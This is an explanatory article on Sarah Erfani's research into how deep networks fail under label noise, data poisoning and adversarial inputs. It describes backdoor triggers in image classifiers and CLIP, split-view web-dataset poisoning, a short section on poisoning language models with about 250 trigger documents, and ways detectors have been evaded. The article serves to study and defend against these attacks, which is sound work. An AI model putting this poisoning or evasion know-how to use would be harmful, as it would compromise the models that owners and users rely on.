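# What Sarah Erfani's research implies about the security and reliability of deep learning

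## Sarah Erfani's work, and what wrong labels do to a network

Sarah Monazam Erfani is a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, whose *Academic staff* list gives her title as professor. She studies how machine-learning systems fail when their data is flawed, whether by accident or through tampering. Most of this work concerns deep neural networks, programs with many layers of adjustable numbers that learn a task from examples.

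Erfani came to the subject from anomaly detection, the search for records that do not fit the pattern of the rest. The publication list on the University of Melbourne's *Sarah Erfani* page begins in 2011 with a paper on streams of network data. Her papers from the next few years are largely about detecting unusual sensor readings without exposing the people who supplied them. In 2016 she co-wrote a technical report, with Laurent Amsaleg as first author, on how easily small changes to an input can mislead a classifier. Much of the list from 2018 onwards is work of this kind, called adversarial machine learning. Part of the funding came from Australia's Defence Science & Technology Group and the research body Data61, which provided $1.014 million for a project on adversarial machine learning for cybersecurity between 2017 and 2022.

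Erfani wrote nearly all of these papers with colleagues. Xingjun Ma, now at Fudan University, is first author of both label-noise papers discussed below, and James Bailey of Melbourne is last author of both. Erfani supervised Hanxun Huang's doctorate with Bailey and Hadi Dolatabadi's with Christopher Leckie, and both students went on to lead papers on tampered training data. She also works with Andrew Cullen and Benjamin Rubinstein on certificates, which are proofs that a model's prediction stays the same for every change up to a stated size.

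### Her public statements on AI safety

In December 2025 Erfani, then an associate professor, received a Young Tall Poppy award, an Australian prize for early-career scientists who also explain their work to the public. She said the award inspires her to "keep pushing the boundaries of AI safety" so that her research protects communities (ADM+S Centre, *ADM+S Researcher Sarah Erfani wins Award for AI Safety Research*, 2025). The award citation credits her with patented technologies and with systems that government and industry have adopted, but it names none of them (Australian Institute of Policy and Science, *A/Prof Sarah Erfani*, 2025).

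She has been more direct about privacy. In *Blocking AI to keep your personal data your own*, Erfani (2021) told general readers that photographs they post on social media are used to train facial recognition systems without their consent, and that they have almost no control over what happens next.

Erfani has co-written one text on the fear that AI might take over, *Toward the Starting Line* (Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie, 2017). The three argued that research on human-level AI had not properly begun, because nobody could define creativity or flexibility mathematically and because the systems of the day did only the narrow tasks people set them. They called the warnings of the time "a borderline scare campaign" and wrote that "there is no need to panic when it comes to AGI progress" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). They were judging the AI of 2017, and their premise that systems do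 only narrow tasks no longer holds. Erfani appears to have said nothing in public about pausing or regulating AI development.

Erfani also co-wrote *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of attacks on large models, including language models, image generators and agents, and of proposed defences. The survey reviews defences for each type of attack only "if available", and it lists "scalable and effective defense mechanisms" among the field's open challenges, along with better safety evaluations and sustainable data practices. Because it has 48 authors, it is better read as a position she has signed than as her individual view. Her interests have continued to change since then. An online index of her recent papers, headed *Sarah Erfani*, lists two from 2026, one a survey of attacks on embodied AI such as robots and the other on detecting anomalies in a model's internal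 workings.

### Training, loss and where things go wrong

A network that classifies images takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each class. To train it, engineers collect labelled pictures and choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the labelled class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower the average loss over many full passes through the data, called epochs. The goal is high accuracy on test pictures that the network has not seen.

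This procedure doesn't check whether the label is right. A picture of a cat labeled "truck" changes the network as much as any other example, and usually more, because a network that has correctly learned about cats will have a large loss on it. Training examples with wrong labels are called label noise. Label noise doesn't require an attacker, since tired annotators and web searches produce plenty of it. When there is an attacker, the assumption is that they can change some labels and nothing else.

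Data poisoning requires more access. The attacker can add or alter some of the training examples, including the pictures and perhaps the labels, but does not run the training or touch the finished model. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, which is a learned link between a chosen pattern and a chosen output. In the third kind of failure, the training was clean and the attacker controls only the input to the finished model. The attacker makes an adversarial example by changing the input slightly until the model gets it wrong. Some studies of these attacks assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model, while others assume the attacker can only send it queries and see the answers.

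### Counting neighbours

Several of Erfani's papers rely on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a geometric measure that the mathematician and computer scientist Michael Houle developed. LID describes how fast the number of neighbours around a data point grows with distance from it.

The idea comes from ordinary space. Double the radius of a disc and its area grows fourfold; double the radius of a ball and its volume grows eightfold. The exponent, 2 or 3, is the dimension, and one can recover it from two measurements:

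LID ≈ ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neighbours within radius r₁ and radius r₂. Suppose a point has 10 neighbours within some radius and 40 within twice that radius. Then LID is ln 4 / ln 2, which is 2, and the data around that point spread out like a sheet, even if each data point is a list of thousands of numbers. With 80 neighbours in place of 40 the answer would be 3. The formal definition replaces the counts with probabilities and takes the limit as the radius shrinks to zero.

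Real data give no such limit, so researchers estimate LID from the distances to a point's k nearest neighbours. They divide each distance by the largest, average the logarithms of these ratios, and divide −1 by that average. If the average is −0.5, the estimate is 2. If most of the neighbours lie near the outer edge of the neighbourhood, the average might be −0.1 and the estimate 10.

### A network starts to memorise

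Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, used LID to track how a network learns from wrong labels. (Ma and Yisen Wang contributed equally; Erfani is the fifth of eight authors.) Earlier studies had shown that deep networks can memorise even completely random labels, and that they tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise. The new paper offered a way to detect the shift from learning patterns to memorising labels without knowing which labels are wrong.

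The team trained a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, once with correct labels and once after replacing 40% of the labels with random wrong ones. They measured LID in the network's second-to-last layer, where each picture is represented by a list of numbers that the final layer uses to classify it. With correct labels, LID fell and then levelled off while test accuracy rose. With wrong labels, LID fell less at first and then climbed, while test accuracy rose and then dropped. The same pattern appeared on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and a hundred-class photograph set (CIFAR-100).

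Ma and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, though their experiments do not test it directly. Early in training, the network's internal representation of the cat labelled "truck" is close to those of other cats. As the network fits the label, it moves that representation towards those of the trucks, where the cat is an outlier, and the region around it has to take on extra dimensions to fit it in.

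The remedy follows from the curve. At each epoch the method, D2L for short, computes the average LID over ten random batches of 128 training examples. When the value rises more than two standard deviations above its recent mean, D2L treats this as the start of memorisation and sets the network back by one epoch. From then on it trains on a blend of the given label and the network's own prediction. The weight on the given label is

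α = exp(−λ × current LID / lowest earlier LID)

where λ is the share of the training schedule already completed. Halfway through, with LID 20% above its minimum, α is exp(−0.6), or 0.55, so the given label counts for a little over half. All this adds only 1 to 2% to the training time.

With 60% of the labels wrong, plain cross-entropy reached 45.5% test accuracy on MNIST and D2L reached 94.7%. On SVHN the figures were 38.5% and 80.9%, and the best other method reached 62.6%. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, cross-entropy reached 73.5% and D2L reached 83.4%, but the best other method, forward correction, came within about half a point of D2L. Forward correction adjusts the network's predictions using a table of how often each class is mistaken for each other class.

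It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from LID. Even if LID stayed at its minimum, the formula for α would lower the weight on the given label as training went on, to exp(−1), or 0.37, by the last epoch. None of the five rival methods stops, returns to an earlier point in training and then relies increasingly on its own predictions, so the comparison does not separate the effect of measuring LID from the effect of this schedule. The noise was also uniform, with every wrong class equally likely, and the paper leaves other kinds to future work.

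### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Two years later, a partly overlapping team changed the loss itself, so they didn't need to monitor anything during training. In *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) started from the known result that, under certain assumptions, a loss tolerates label noise if its values over all the possible labels for an input always add up to the same constant. Cross-entropy lacks this property. The team observed that any loss gains it if you divide the loss for the given label by the sum of the losses for all K classes, because the K normalised values then add up to 1.

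The algebra is short enough to follow in full. Let L be the normalised loss on the true label, and let the noise be uniform at rate n. An example keeps its true label with probability 1 − n, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels turns up with probability n/(K − 1). The losses on those wrong labels add up to 1 − L. So the expected loss is

(1 − n) × L + n/(K − 1) × (1 − L) = (1 − nK/(K − 1)) × L + n/(K − 1)

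The noise multiplies the clean loss by a fixed factor and adds a constant. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the factor is 0.556 and the constant is 0.044. As long as the factor is positive, the model with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. The factor is positive when n is below (K − 1)/K. For ten classes that limit is 90%, the point at which the labels are pure chance.

The normalised losses did badly in practice. As the theory predicts, normalised cross-entropy did not overfit on CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform noise, but it ended up less accurate than ordinary cross-entropy. Mean absolute error, an older loss that already has the constant-sum property, did not converge at all.

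The trouble lies in the division. A network can lower a fraction by raising its denominator, without learning anything about the label. Take three classes and a network that gives the correct one 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. Normalised cross-entropy is 0.28. Now shift the others to 0.59 and 0.01. The correct class still has 0.4 and the network's top choice has become a wrong class, yet the loss has dropped to 0.15. (Ma and colleagues write that the part of the denominator from the wrong classes is largest when those classes share their probability equally. It is in fact smallest there, but the diagnosis survives the slip.)

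Their repair is to add a second loss. They call a loss active if it scores only the labelled class, and passive if it also explicitly pushes down the probability of other classes. The combined loss is a weighted sum of one of each, and it tolerates noise because both parts do. Both passive losses in the paper, mean absolute error and reverse cross-entropy (cross-entropy with label and prediction swapped), simplify to a multiple of one minus the probability of the labelled class. The added term can therefore fall only when that probability rises, and moving probability among the wrong classes doesn't change it. The best support for the pairing is an experiment in which all four mixed pairs learned well, while two active losses together still underfitted, as did two passive ones.

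The table gives test accuracy in per cent under uniform noise, averaged over three runs. "Generalised" is generalised cross-entropy, an earlier compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. "Combined" is normalised plus reverse cross-entropy.

| Data set and loss | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 90.4 | 75.9 | 60.3 | 40.9 | 19.7 |
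| CIFAR-10, generalised | 89.4 | 87.3 | 83.3 | 72.0 | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.0 | 79.8 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 70.9 | 57.0 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, generalised | 69.0 | 65.2 | 58.9 | 45.2 | 16.2 |
| CIFAR-100, combined | 69.0 | 65.3 | 59.5 | 47.1 | 25.8 |

The gain over cross-entropy is large wherever the labels are noisy. The gain over the earlier compromise is small on CIFAR-100 until most of the labels are wrong. The balance between the two parts also needs tuning. Equal weights worked best on CIFAR-10, while putting a hundred times more weight on the active part worked best on CIFAR-100.

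The team did not test the 2020 losses against D2L, and the published results can't be compared across the two papers because the networks and training settings differ. Even plain cross-entropy at 40% noise on CIFAR-10 scores 73.5% in the 2018 paper and 60.3% in the 2020 one. Both papers' rankings of methods are now out of date, but the algebra still holds under its assumptions.

The main assumption is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class and not on the particular picture, whereas human annotators make more mistakes on blurred or ambiguous pictures. For noise that favours certain mistakes, such as trucks labelled as cars, the proof also needs a classifier with zero loss on clean data, which the paper acknowledges may not exist. The gains under such noise are accordingly smaller. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise of this kind, where cats and dogs swap labels and deer become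 horses, the combined loss reached 79.6% accuracy against 75.0% for cross-entropy. That is a gain of under five points, compared with almost 26 for uniform noise at the same rate. The proof also applies only to the best possible model, which training may not find. An attacker who can relabel examples will choose the pictures where a wrong label does the most harm, which the assumption about noise rules out.

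## Altered training data: backdoors, unlearnable examples and web-scale collection

An attacker who can edit the training pictures as well as their labels can do more precise damage than label noise does. Suppose the attacker pastes a small checkerboard into the corner of a few hundred photographs and labels them all "banana". A network trained on them learns to associate the checkerboard with bananas. It classifies ordinary pictures about as well as a network trained on unaltered data, but it labels a picture "banana" whenever the checkerboard appears.

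The checkerboard is the trigger, and the learned link to "banana" is the backdoor. Researchers describe such an attack by its poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker altered, and its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen output. Label noise lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so an owner who tests the model may notice it. A backdoored model passes that test, and so does a model that has undergone targeted poisoning. Targeted poisoning uses no trigger. The attacker picks one picture in advance and arranges the training data so that the model gets that picture wrong.

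### The part of the picture that matters

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, looked at which pixels a backdoored network actually uses. (Erfani is the third of four authors.) Their method, Cognitive Distillation, takes a trained network f and a picture x and searches for the smallest part of the picture that still produces the same output. It does so by learning a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that minimises

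|f(x) − f(masked x)| + α × (sum of the mask) + β × (roughness of the mask)

The mask keeps pixels where its value is near 1 and replaces pixels where its value is near 0 with random noise. The constants α and β set how strongly the search favours small, smooth masks.

The mask covered much of the main object in a clean picture but was small and scattered in a backdoored one, even for the eight attacks whose trigger spreads over the whole picture. When the team cut those eight triggers down to about 40% of the picture and trained new networks on them, the attacks worked about as well as before. A network seems to learn only the simplest part of the trigger.

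Mask size can therefore be used to detect poisoned examples. The usual measure of such a detector is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for guessing. Across 12 attacks, Cognitive Distillation averaged 96.45%, and the best of five competing methods averaged 84.62%. Huang and colleagues also ran it on a set of celebrity photographs with no planted triggers. The pictures with the smallest masks showed that a gender classifier relied on blond hair and heavy makeup, biases in the data that act as shortcuts in much the same way as a planted trigger.

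### Why CLIP needs so little poison

CLIP learns from pictures and captions taken from the web, without the human labelling that the networks above relied on. One encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers (its embedding) and another does the same for a caption. Training pulls each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the class whose caption embedding is closest to the picture's.

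In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) stamped a small patch on 300 of the 3 million pictures in the Conceptual Captions dataset (CC3M) and gave them captions about the target class. The backdoor worked about half the time with a poisoning rate of 0.01%, whereas attacks on ordinary supervised training generally use rates of 1 to 10%. Targeted poisoning with just three pictures succeeded 40% of the time.

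If every poisoned picture had the same caption, training could reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding, without changing the image encoder. Attackers don't have this problem when labels are fixed. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions that all mention the target, which made it easier to move the pictures' embeddings instead. In the backdoored model, two unrelated pictures with the patch had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs.

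Dataset size explains much of the contrast in rates. With 300 poisoned pictures, the attack worked equally well on 50,000 training pairs and on 3 million, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Most of the supervised attacks in the Cognitive Distillation study succeeded at least 90% of the time with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. That is 500 of its 50,000 training pictures, which is not far from 300. Web data is different because nobody looks at it before training. Carlini and Terzis also found that larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with a million parameters, sometimes worked at 5 million and worked every time at 30 million.

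### Finding poison by its neighbours

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, use the rarity of poisoned pictures to detect them. They train CLIP on the suspect data, compute every picture's embedding, and compare each picture with a random batch of about 2,000 others. A clean picture has many similar pictures nearby, while a poisoned one is far from the clean pictures, in a region created by the trigger. When 0.01% of the data is poisoned, there is a roughly 80% chance that the batch contains no other poisoned picture, so a poisoned picture usually has no close neighbors in it.

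The simplest score is the distance to the 16th nearest neighbour. A better one, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), divides that distance by each of the 16 neighbours' distance to its own 16th nearest neighbour, then averages the ratios. If a picture is 0.6 from its 16th nearest neighbour and each of its 16 neighbours is 0.3 from its own, the score is 2. A variant called DAO raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), so the same picture would score 8 if each neighbour's LID were 3.

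The table shows AUC in per cent for four of the 20 combinations of attack and encoder. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are two common image encoder designs. In the clean-label attack, the attacker stamps the patch only on pictures whose captions already mention bananas, and changes no captions.

| Encoder and attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Cognitive Distillation | Distance | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
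| ResNet-50, patch | 0.01% | 100% | 97.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, clean-label | 0.07% | 95% | 48.7 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
| ViT-B/16, patch | 0.1% | 99.8% | 8.4 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 95.3 |
| ViT-B/16, clean-label | 0.07% | 19% | 50.3 | 69.2 | 71.5 | 70.8 |

The headline result is for the patch on ResNet-50, where SLOF and DAO both reached 99.86%. The scores in the bottom row are low, but that attack succeeded only 19% of the time. The result on CC12M, a larger dataset of the same kind, is more worrying because a clean-label attack succeeded 91.5% of the time and SLOF reached only 89.7%. The attack in the first row succeeded every time, whereas Carlini and Terzis succeeded about half the time at the same poisoning rate. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues wrote their poisoned captions from the templates the classifier uses, while Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the training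 data.

Cognitive Distillation did not transfer well to CLIP. The team had to reverse its rule because poisoned pictures tended to have larger masks on CLIP. Even the reversed rule failed for the patch on ViT-B/16, where the 8.4% in the table means that it usually rated clean pictures as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Cognitive Distillation also took 11.2 hours to score the dataset on four A100 graphics processors, while the neighbour-based scores took about 15 minutes. Those 15 minutes exclude training the CLIP model that supplies the embeddings, which takes about 100 processor-hours.

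Most of the flagged pictures can be clean even when the AUC is high. To catch 95% of the roughly 230 patched pictures, SLOF would also flag 0.25% of the clean ones, or nearly 6,000. For the clean-label attack, it would flag 11% of the clean ones, or about 260,000. The team accepted losing clean pictures. They removed the 10% of the data that DAO ranked most suspicious and retrained a ResNet-50 model from scratch.

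The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, while the models, which are small by CLIP's standards, slipped from 17.0% to 16.2% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Success also fell to zero for the clean-label attack and to below 1% for most others. It was still 9.6% for a trigger that applies a photo filter to the whole picture, and 15% when three triggers had three different targets. Adding a second training objective, which also compares pictures with each other, brought every attack down to 0.3% or less. Filtering can miss some poisoned pictures and still stop an attack, as long as too few remain for it to work.

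### When the detector should work

The method suits a defender who has the whole dataset, controls the training and faces an attacker who can only alter data. The poison should also be rare, though the team's explanation for this is incomplete. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch contains about 100 poisoned pictures, so a poisoned picture's 16th neighbour could easily be poisoned too, yet plain distance still ranked the patched pictures perfectly. At a rate of 10%, plain distance fell to 95% and SLOF to 63%, but both recovered when the team used 256 neighbours instead of 16. LID alone was an unreliable detector because its AUC fell from 99.3% at a rate of 0.01% to 0.3% at 1%.

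Huang and colleagues tried one attack designed to evade detection, in which the attacker also controls the training and penalises high SLOF scores on the poisoned pictures, but detection improved slightly. They conclude that the method is robust to such attacks, though one failed attempt with one trigger is weak evidence. The clean-label results suggest that an attacker might do better by leaving the captions natural and varied.

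Later work uses triggers that leave no pattern to find. *C² Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary concept, such as water, as the trigger. The attacker relabels the 1% of training pictures in which the concept is strongest, without changing any pixels, so that the model classifies a duck on a lake as a boat. The 2025 detection study tested no trigger of this kind. Pictures of water have many natural neighbours, so there is reason to doubt that a density score would single them out. The attacker also controls the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), whereas the detection method assumes that the defender does.

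In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) consider companies that pay a supplier to adapt CLIP to their own task. The supplier can put a backdoor in a small added network and leave both encoders untouched. Screening the data cannot tell the buyer whether the delivered model is safe, so they examine the model itself. For each class, they search for a faint pattern that makes the model assign unrelated pictures to that class. If this is unusually easy for a class, they treat it as a sign of a backdoor. The test was right about 47 of 50 models.

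There is also a theoretical warning about detectors in general. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses kernel regression, a simpler method that behaves like a very wide neural network. In one common version, poison that shifts the output by Δf leaves a spike in the curvature of the loss of size

(r² / ℓ⁴) × (Δf)²

where r is the distance from the poisoned examples to the triggered input, and ℓ is the distance over which the method treats two inputs as similar. Once r is small compared with ℓ, making it ten times smaller cuts the spike a hundredfold and hardly changes Δf. The poison works and the curvature doesn't show it. This result is about detectors that look for such spikes, and it does not settle whether a method based on neighbours would miss the same poison.

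### A birthday cake in the data

The team also ran their detector on the original CC3M data, which they had not poisoned. Placeholder pictures with the message that an image is no longer available ranked near the top, as did several near-identical pictures with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The cake appears 798 times, which is more than the 300 poisoned pictures that Carlini and Terzis needed.

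The team tested whether models had learned it as a trigger. Starting from one of the cake pictures, they searched for a pattern that would pull any picture's embedding towards the cake caption. When they pasted the pattern onto ImageNet test pictures, it worked on 92.38% of them with their own model. A pattern found in the same way worked on 98.92% with a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project. OpenCLIP trained that model on CC12M, so the count of 798 does not apply to its training data.

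This is probably an accidental backdoor, though the evidence doesn't prove it, if "backdoor" means a learned link between a trigger and an output, whether or not someone planted it. Nobody is known to have planted this one. A model should match a picture of a birthday cake to a caption about a birthday cake, but it is strange that the pattern overrides everything else in the picture. A thorough search can also find patterns that fool a model with no backdoor, so Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with "a photo of great white shark" as the target. Those patterns worked only 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the shark searches started from random noise and the cake search started from a cake.

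### Datasets that change after publication

The placeholder pictures are part of a wider problem with datasets such as CC3M, which are lists of links and captions. Everyone who uses one downloads the pictures again, and a link that led to a photograph when the maintainers made the list may now lead to an error message. The team could retrieve only 2.3 million of CC3M's roughly 3 million pairs.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning. The dataset's list of web addresses stays fixed, but whoever controls an address can change what it serves. Domain names expire, and an attacker can buy one that a dataset still links to. The paper's second attack needs no lasting control over any site. Wikipedia makes its official snapshots by going through articles in a predictable order,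 so an attacker can work out when the snapshot will reach a page and edit it just before.

Better data provenance, the record of where data came from and whether it has changed since, would help with both. A dataset's maintainers could publish a digital fingerprint of each file, and users could reject any download that doesn't match. This check would also reject files with harmless changes such as resizing, and it would miss poison that was there from the start, because the poisoned file would match its published fingerprint.

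### Do the findings carry over to language models?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Carlini and Terzis saw the same pattern in CLIP, which suggests that a bigger dataset gives little protection.

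Adding clean data may even help the attacker. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that, in small models, poisoned data with little effect of its own can create a hidden backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting data. Large models may behave differently. Training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model behave badly.

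We have less reason to be confident that the defence would carry over to language models. The 2025 detector looks for poisoned images using embeddings that CLIP's training has arranged by similarity. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and new experiments are needed to test whether poisoned documents would stand out from their neighbours in the same way.

### Poisoning your own photographs

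The same techniques can help people who don't want companies to train on their pictures. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021; Erfani was third of five authors) proposed that users add noise to a photograph before posting it. The noise changes each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to see.

The team chose noise that makes the network's error as small as possible, because networks still learn from pictures with noise that makes the error as large as possible. They alternate between training a network for a few steps and adjusting the noise on each picture to minimize the error. When a network later trains on these pictures, its error is already close to zero, so it has almost nothing to correct and learns little about what they show.

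Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 95% to 19.9% when every training picture carried its own noise, and to 16.4% when all the pictures in a class shared one noise pattern. But if a fifth of the pictures stayed clean, accuracy was about 87%, slightly above the 84% from training on the clean fifth alone. The method therefore does little to stop a company from building a good model, but it can keep a person's own pictures from contributing much. In a test with 50 protected people among more than 10,000 others, a face recognition model identified the protected people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. But a model that judged whether two photographs show the same person still did well on the protected people, because everyone else's pictures had taught it how faces differ.

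Two years later, Erfani helped break the protection. In *The Devil's Advocate*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023) used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures step by step. They added enough random noise to a protected picture to mask the protective noise but not the content, then used the diffusion model to remove the noise. On CIFAR-10 with the 2021 noise, this raised test accuracy from 24.85% to 90.95%, compared with 94.50% for a network trained on the original pictures. Accuracy recovered to between 86% and 92% for all seven protection methods they tried. A diffusion model trained on a different set of pictures did about as well.

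Converting the pictures to greyscale was enough to counter the 2021 noise, bringing accuracy back to 92.09%. Greyscale failed badly against some of the other methods, though, which is the reason to use the heavier diffusion model.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also argue from a theorem that data can't be both protected and pleasant to look at, since stronger protection needs more visible noise. The theorem gives little support to this claim, because its conditions can hold only when the mean squared error it allows across colour values is above 5.6, and the mean squared difference between two images on the usual scale of −1 to 1 can't exceed 4. The experiments are the better argument, along with the fact that a user protects a photograph only once, when posting it, while a company can keep the copy until someone invents a way to remove the noise.

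## Altered inputs: adversarial examples and the detectors built against them

An attacker who can't reach the training data can still alter the inputs to the finished model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call an altered input x′ an adversarial example if it is close to the original x and the model gets it wrong. With a limit ε on the size of the change, the two conditions are

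‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and c(x′) ≠ c*(x)

where c(x′) is the class the model assigns and c*(x) is the true class of the original. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring its size.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. A CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If an attacker shifts all of them by 8/255, the perturbation has size 0.031 under the L∞ norm, which is the largest single shift. Its size is 1.74 under the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. Changing three of the numbers from 0 to 1 gives almost the same L2 size but an L∞ size of 1. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless it states the norm and the maximum perturbation size.

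An attacker with full access to the model finds the perturbation using much the same calculation that trains a network. The attacker leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the picture in hundreds or thousands of small steps to raise the loss, which training would lower.

An adversarial example can resemble a backdoor trigger, but it can fool a model trained on clean data, so removing poisoned data from the training set does not defend against it.

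### Why high dimension helps the attacker

Laurent Amsaleg, Erfani and colleagues offered a geometric reason why such small changes can be enough. The argument appears in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2017) and *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020). Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) summarise the 2017 result in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, saying that the perturbation needed to change the order of a point's nearest neighbours shrinks towards zero as the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and the number of data points both go to infinity.

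Suppose the number of neighbours around a point grows as distance to the power m, where m is the number of dimensions. The 100th neighbour is then 100^(1/m) times as far away as the nearest, which is ten times as far in two dimensions but only 1.047 times as far in 100 dimensions. Suppose also that the nearest neighbour is a cat, the 100th is a truck, and they lie at right angles as seen from the point. To make the truck the nearest, an attacker has to move the point towards it by 4.95 times the original distance to the cat in two dimensions, but by only 0.046 times that distance in 100 dimensions.

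The argument assumes a classifier that copies the label of the nearest neighbour, which deep networks don't do. It also describes a limit, so it doesn't give the size of the perturbation for a real dataset. It is a reason to expect deep networks to be vulnerable to small perturbations, but it doesn't guarantee that such perturbations exist.

### The LID detector and its defeat

In the 2018 paper, Ma and eight co-authors, with Erfani listed fourth, asked instead whether LID is higher around an altered input than around a normal one. They expected it to be, because an attacker can change every pixel value, and most such changes lead away from the region where real pictures lie. The altered picture then has neighbours from several classes, which together spread out in more directions than one class does. In their illustration, two points have the same number of neighbours at the same average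 distance, but the normal point has an LID of 1.53 and the adversarial one 4.36.

To build a detector, the researchers computed each picture's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer of a network, using its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among 100 normal pictures. They then trained a simple classifier on these values to separate adversarial pictures from normal ones and from pictures with random noise. Against the strongest of five attacks, the detector's AUC was 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN, while the best rival reached 95.4%, 93.8% and 90.7%. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector did less well against two simpler attacks, with an AUC of about 82%. The difference in LID there appeared only in the network's later layers, so the evidence is more about how the network represents pictures than about the pictures themselves.

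The team also attacked their own detector by searching for perturbations that fooled the network and kept LID low. The search failed at least 95.7% of the time on each dataset, and it always failed when the detector used all the layers. However, the search targeted LID at only one layer, which makes the 100% failure rate less impressive.

Athalye and colleagues published their reply the next month. They examined nine recent defences and found that seven, including the LID detector, relied on "obfuscated gradients". Such defences make it hard for an attacker to calculate which way to change the input, but the network is still vulnerable. Adversarial examples made for the undefended network, by an attacker unaware of the LID detector, got past it if the network was highly confident in its wrong answer. They reported an accuracy of 5% on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.031.

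Ma and colleagues had used the attacks' default settings and left variations in confidence to future work. They also described LID mainly as a way to characterise adversarial examples, and they told Athalye's team that they did not intend the detector as a defence. But their paper presented the failed attack as evidence of robustness.

Where an input lies relative to the boundary between classes may explain part of the failure. An input that the network barely misclassifies lies near the boundary and has neighbours from both classes, while one it misclassifies confidently may lie deep inside the wrong class, where LID is normal. But confidence can't fully explain the failure, because the detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 99.8% against one of the five original attacks that ran for a fixed 50 steps and probably pushed inputs well past the boundary.

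Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found a second gap when they made the adversarial examples on a different network from the one under attack. LID was ineffective at characterising these examples. The original measurements remain valid for the five attacks at their default settings, but high LID is not a general property of adversarial examples. The detector's defeat doesn't affect the argument of Amsaleg and colleagues, which concerns the dimension around the original input, or the use of LID to detect memorised labels, where nobody is trying to evade the measurement. Erfani and her colleagues kept working on the idea, and her publication list includes *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), with Sandamal Weerasinghe as first author.

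Adversarial training held up best of the nine defences. It creates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. A network trained this way kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. Experiments can't show this, which is the argument for using certificates.

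### One perturbation for many models

Attackers usually fit an adversarial example to one picture. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) made a single perturbation that works on many pictures and on models they had not used to create it. It changes each pixel value by at most 12/255.

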